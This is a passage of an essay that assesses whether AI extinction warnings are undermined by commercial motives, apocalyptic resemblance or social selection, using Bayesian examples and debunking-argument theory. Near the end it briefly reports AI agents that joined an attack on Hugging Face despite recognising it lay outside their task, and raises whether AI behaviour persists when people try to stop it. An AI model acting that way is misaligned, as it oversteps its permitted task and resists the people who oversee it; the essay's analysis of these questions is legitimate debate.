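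The resemblance between AI risk writing and apocalyptic religion does not show that the writing is wrong. A nuclear war would also look much like the Book of Revelation, and governments were right to worry about one. The resemblance is also weaker than it seems, since *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, does not present the machines' victory as leading to paradise. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* makes a similar distinction. Christian millenarians expected Christ to turn society into a permanent utopia, whereas the popular fear that technology will destroy civilisation dates only from the aftermath of the First World War.

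Palladium has a better reason for doubt in the record of failed predictions. Since 1918 many people have expected modern weapons, overpopulation, pollution or a hotter climate to end civilisation, and it is still here. The article adds that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should evaluate separately from the trend. A poor record is a fair but limited reason to start with a low estimate. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of extinction, so the surviving record would consist of failures however dangerous the technologies had been. Some dangers may also have receded because people acted on the warnings.

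### Extinction as a sales pitch

Explaining claims about AI risk by the interests of those who make them became common in September and October 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Richard Seymour argued this way in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He borrows the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech, who coined it for criticism that relies on hype and adds to it. Seymour argues that when an industry says its product might end the human race, it is also saying the product is immensely powerful. The danger then becomes a reason to build faster, because careful companies have to develop the technology before careless ones do. Silva and Oduro similarly write that the threat of apocalypse has spurred people to develop superintelligence first.

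Seymour believes that Coxon and Evan Hubinger mean what they say. According to Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), he objects that unfounded threats divert both opposition and regulation from falling wages, data centres' water and energy use, and systems that fraudsters can exploit.

Michael Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, takes a milder view. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), he says that the risks can be real, and so can the rewards of the trillion-dollar share offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic are considering. He thinks a warning can also be an advertisement, "intentional or not", because an AI able to wipe out civilisation would surely be able to answer emails too.

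The economics writer Noah Smith had argued the opposite in March. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith 2026), a door-to-door salesman offers a microwave that cooks perfectly, paralyses its owners, and has a 2 to 25 per cent chance of destroying the human race. Smith took the range from figures Sam Altman and Dario Amodei once gave for AI.

Both could be right about different audiences. The warnings may convince investors that AI is powerful while making parents think it is dangerous, and Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular. But there is little evidence that the warnings sell anything. In *The extinction pitch*, a reprint of his essay, Seymour (2026) observes that apocalyptic claims have not hurt the companies' valuations and puts Anthropic's at $965 billion. This does not show that the claims raised those valuations. A proper test would examine what companies tell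 investors in private, and whether money arrives faster after a warning than after a new product.

The benefit of a belief also doesn't explain why people hold it unless something connects the two. Since Seymour grants that the researchers are sincere, the connection can't be a plan on their part. It could be selection, if companies hire, promote or tolerate people who talk about extinction and get rid of people who call the product ordinary. This is plausible, but it would need evidence.

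The dates also fit poorly with the explanation that the warnings are a sales pitch. Bostrom, a philosopher with no chatbot to sell, published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Seymour notes that fear of AI was already part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015. Commercial interest may help explain why so many people hear the warnings now, but it explains their origin much less well.

Companies also have reasons to play down danger. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* describes a meeting of G20 technology ministers, weeks before Coxon resigned, at which the American government promoted a hands-off approach to AI regulation. Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang took part. Talk of extinction is unlikely to help companies get lighter rules. Some critics of the industry also think it is a mistake to focus on hype. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* accepts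 that there is plenty of hype but calls criticism focused on it "dangerously inadequate" for understanding AI's actual effects, for instance on jobs.

### What a motive does to a warning

Even if the sales-pitch explanation were entirely correct, it would not follow that AI is safe. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but house fires are still a real danger. Inferring that a claim is false from its origin is invalid, and Serazio avoids doing so. Philip Ball comes closer to it, because questions about where the warnings came from could not by themselves support the claim in his headline that AI is not what will kill us.

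A speaker's motive can still matter a great deal to someone who relies on the speaker's word. Most readers cannot check what happens inside Anthropic, so they treat an insider's warning as testimony. How much it should change their beliefs depends on how much more likely insiders are to warn when the danger is real than when it is not.

Take a reader who starts by giving the danger a 10 per cent chance of being real. Suppose that insiders would issue a warning with probability 0.8 if it were real and 0.2 if it were not. Bayes' rule gives the chance that it is real, given the warning:

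(0.8 × 0.1) ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.26 ≈ 31%

The same calculation can be done with 1,000 imaginary industries, 100 of them dangerous. Insiders raise the alarm in 80 of the dangerous industries and in 180 of the 900 safe ones, so 80 of the 260 industries with an alarm are dangerous.

Now suppose that warnings are good for business, so that insiders would issue one with probability 0.7 even if there were no danger. There are then 630 false alarms instead of 180, and the estimate becomes 80 ÷ 710, or about 11 per cent. The starting estimate was 10 per cent, so the reader has learned almost nothing from the warning.

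The discount goes no further than that. Someone who started at 10 per cent and then learned of the profit motive has no reason to drop to 1 per cent, because the motive removes support for the claim of danger but is not evidence of safety. The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. All the probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Situation | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Estimate after a warning |
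|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders have no stake | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% |
| Warnings are good for business | 0.8 | 0.7 | 11% |
| Warnings are costly to the speaker | 0.5 | 0.05 | 53% |
| Companies boast of imaginary dangers and hide real ones | 0.3 | 0.7 | 5% |

In the last row, the warning is evidence against the danger. A critic who draws that conclusion must argue that insiders would be *less* likely to speak up if the danger were real, perhaps because lawyers would silence them. This position is coherent, and industries have hidden real dangers before. But neither Seymour nor Serazio argues for it, and a motive to exaggerate is not enough to support that conclusion.

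Deciding which row fits a speaker takes evidence about that speaker. Coxon left before his shares vested, which suggests that the row on costly warnings fits him. If executives are as guarded with the press as he said, they understate their beliefs in public, though readers have only his word and that of a few colleagues for this. An executive who is about to sell shares to the public belongs closer to the row on good business. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", as Ball reports. Hinton has no AI company to promote, but he does have a stake in his reputation for warning about AI's dangers.

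Counting the people who make a claim can mislead as badly as ignoring their motives. Hubinger, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton all backed Coxon. Four independent warnings, each as informative as the one in the first row of the table, would raise the reader's estimate from 10 per cent to about 97 per cent. That is far too high, because the four had worked for the same company and presumably read much of the same research, and three of them spoke up in support of the first. If they were all repeating one judgement, the estimate should stay at 31 per cent. The right figure is somewhere between 31 and 97 per cent.

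An argument's social origins don't count against it when readers can check the argument for themselves. Seymour's essay contains an example. According to Internazionale, he objects that OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, only after working from the results of two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. He adds that the Clay Mathematics Institute still considers the problem unsolved. Buckmaster and Alpöge's contribution affects how much credit OpenAI deserves, but not whether the proof is valid, which mathematicians can check line by line without considering what OpenAI had to gain.

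Arguments about AI risk are rarely so tidy, but parts of them can be checked in much the same way. Seymour writes of the attack on Hugging Face that the models did as they were told and "Nothing went rogue". METR's investigators found that agents had recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. The way to settle this disagreement is to read the agents' transcripts. Whether OpenAI liked the publicity matters only as a reason to ask if the company withheld any of them.

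### Debunking arguments

A speaker's motive gives listeners reason to put less weight on the testimony, while a debunking argument challenges the believer's own justification. The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrated the idea with a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Someone who discovered they had been slipped the pill years ago, and who had no other grounds for the belief, should stop being confident of it until they had looked it up, even though Napoleon did lose at Waterloo.

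Guy Kahane gave debunking arguments a standard form in 2011. The first premise is that a certain process explains why a person holds a belief, and the second is that this process does not track the truth, so it would have produced the belief whether or not it was true. If both premises hold and the person has no independent support for the belief, it is unjustified. The argument therefore does not apply to someone who got a belief about the Napoleonic Wars from a pill but later confirmed it by studying them. A critic should also check that the same reasoning does not undermine the critic's own views. Even a successful debunking argument only obliges the believer to suspend judgement.

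If someone simply picked up an estimate of the chance of catastrophe from housemates who would have said the same thing whatever the evidence, its origin counts against it, as with the belief about Waterloo. This objection doesn't apply if the person reached the same number by testing the arguments.

The TESCREAL genealogy does poorly by this standard when critics use it against the fear of extinction. It can't explain why some heirs of the Extropians are terrified and others delighted, and it doesn't apply to people like Hinton, who attributes his change of mind to what language models could do. The religious reading could at least be tested. If Jewish and Christian stories about the end of the world cause the fear, researchers who grew up without those stories should feel it less, other things being equal. But the Social Science Research Council article infers the cause only from the resemblance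 between the stories and the fear.

Selection within the companies is a more promising basis for a debunking argument. Marks says that more senior employees at AI developers tend to be more concerned. They may be more concerned because they know more. But if a company's founders feared AI and promoted people who agreed with them, its senior staff would be worried whether or not there was much to worry about. Their agreement would then be poor evidence of danger, however sincere they were. To distinguish between these explanations, a sociologist could ask staff what they believed before they were hired, or check whether senior staff are also more concerned at companies whose founders never worried about AI.

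Smith cites a 2023 survey of about 800 published AI researchers, roughly a third of whom put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10 per cent or more. Anthropic's promotions cannot explain those answers, though they may still reflect the common tendency to think one's own field unusually important.

### The same test for sceptics, investors and critics

Anyone who discounts warnings because of who makes them has to treat reassurance in the same way. Suppose the estimate of danger again starts at 10 per cent, and an expert would call the fears overblown with probability 0.8 if there were no danger and 0.2 if there were. Hearing the expert say this lowers the estimate to about 3 per cent. If the expert's employer would suffer under strict regulation, and this raises the 0.2 to 0.7, the estimate falls only to about 9 per cent. Yann LeCun's years at Meta are a reason to be less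 reassured by his confidence, but they don't suggest that he is wrong. Whether his arguments about what language models cannot do are correct depends on what the models go on to do.

The money people invest in AI is informative about profits but much less so about extinction. A fund that buys shares in Anthropic does well if AI makes money and humanity survives. If humanity does not survive, the fund is no worse off for having bought the shares. A high valuation is therefore consistent with almost any view of the danger, and neither side should use it as evidence. Investors' essays against regulation are testimony from people with an obvious stake in the outcome.

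Academic and left-wing critics have interests too. Gebru founded an institute that competes with AI safety for attention, and said in the Truthdig conversation that she felt effective altruists were preventing her from doing her job. Torres left the longtermist movement and has made a career partly out of criticising it. Contributors to the special issue that published Gebru and Torres's paper reviewed one another's work. A reader who would dismiss a safety paper for similar reasons should be equally wary of this one. Torres's past can be seen as a source of grievance or of inside knowledge, and so can Coxon's.

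Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* applies a social explanation to the sceptics. It quotes The Nation, The New Republic and other publications to show that they have converged on one line, that language models merely predict the next word and so cannot really know anything. If writers at these publications took the line from each other, four articles are little more evidence than one, as with the four researchers at Anthropic. Transformer has a stake too, since its main funder also pays for much AI safety work. The left is also less uniform than the quotations suggest. Eight days before it ran Seymour's essay, Jacobin published *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), in which Garrison Lovely treats AI as a source of existential risks and wants to curb the industry's power to manage those risks.

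The claim about predicting words can be examined no matter who repeats it. Developers first train a model to predict the next word, but that doesn't settle what the model has to learn to predict well. Researchers investigate this by giving models new problems and examining what happens inside them. Seymour's argument that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat should be examined in the same way. He may well be right that "goal" is only a convenient description of regular behaviour. Even then, it matters in practice whether the behaviour persists when people try to stop it, and researchers can test that without first establishing who profits from the answer.
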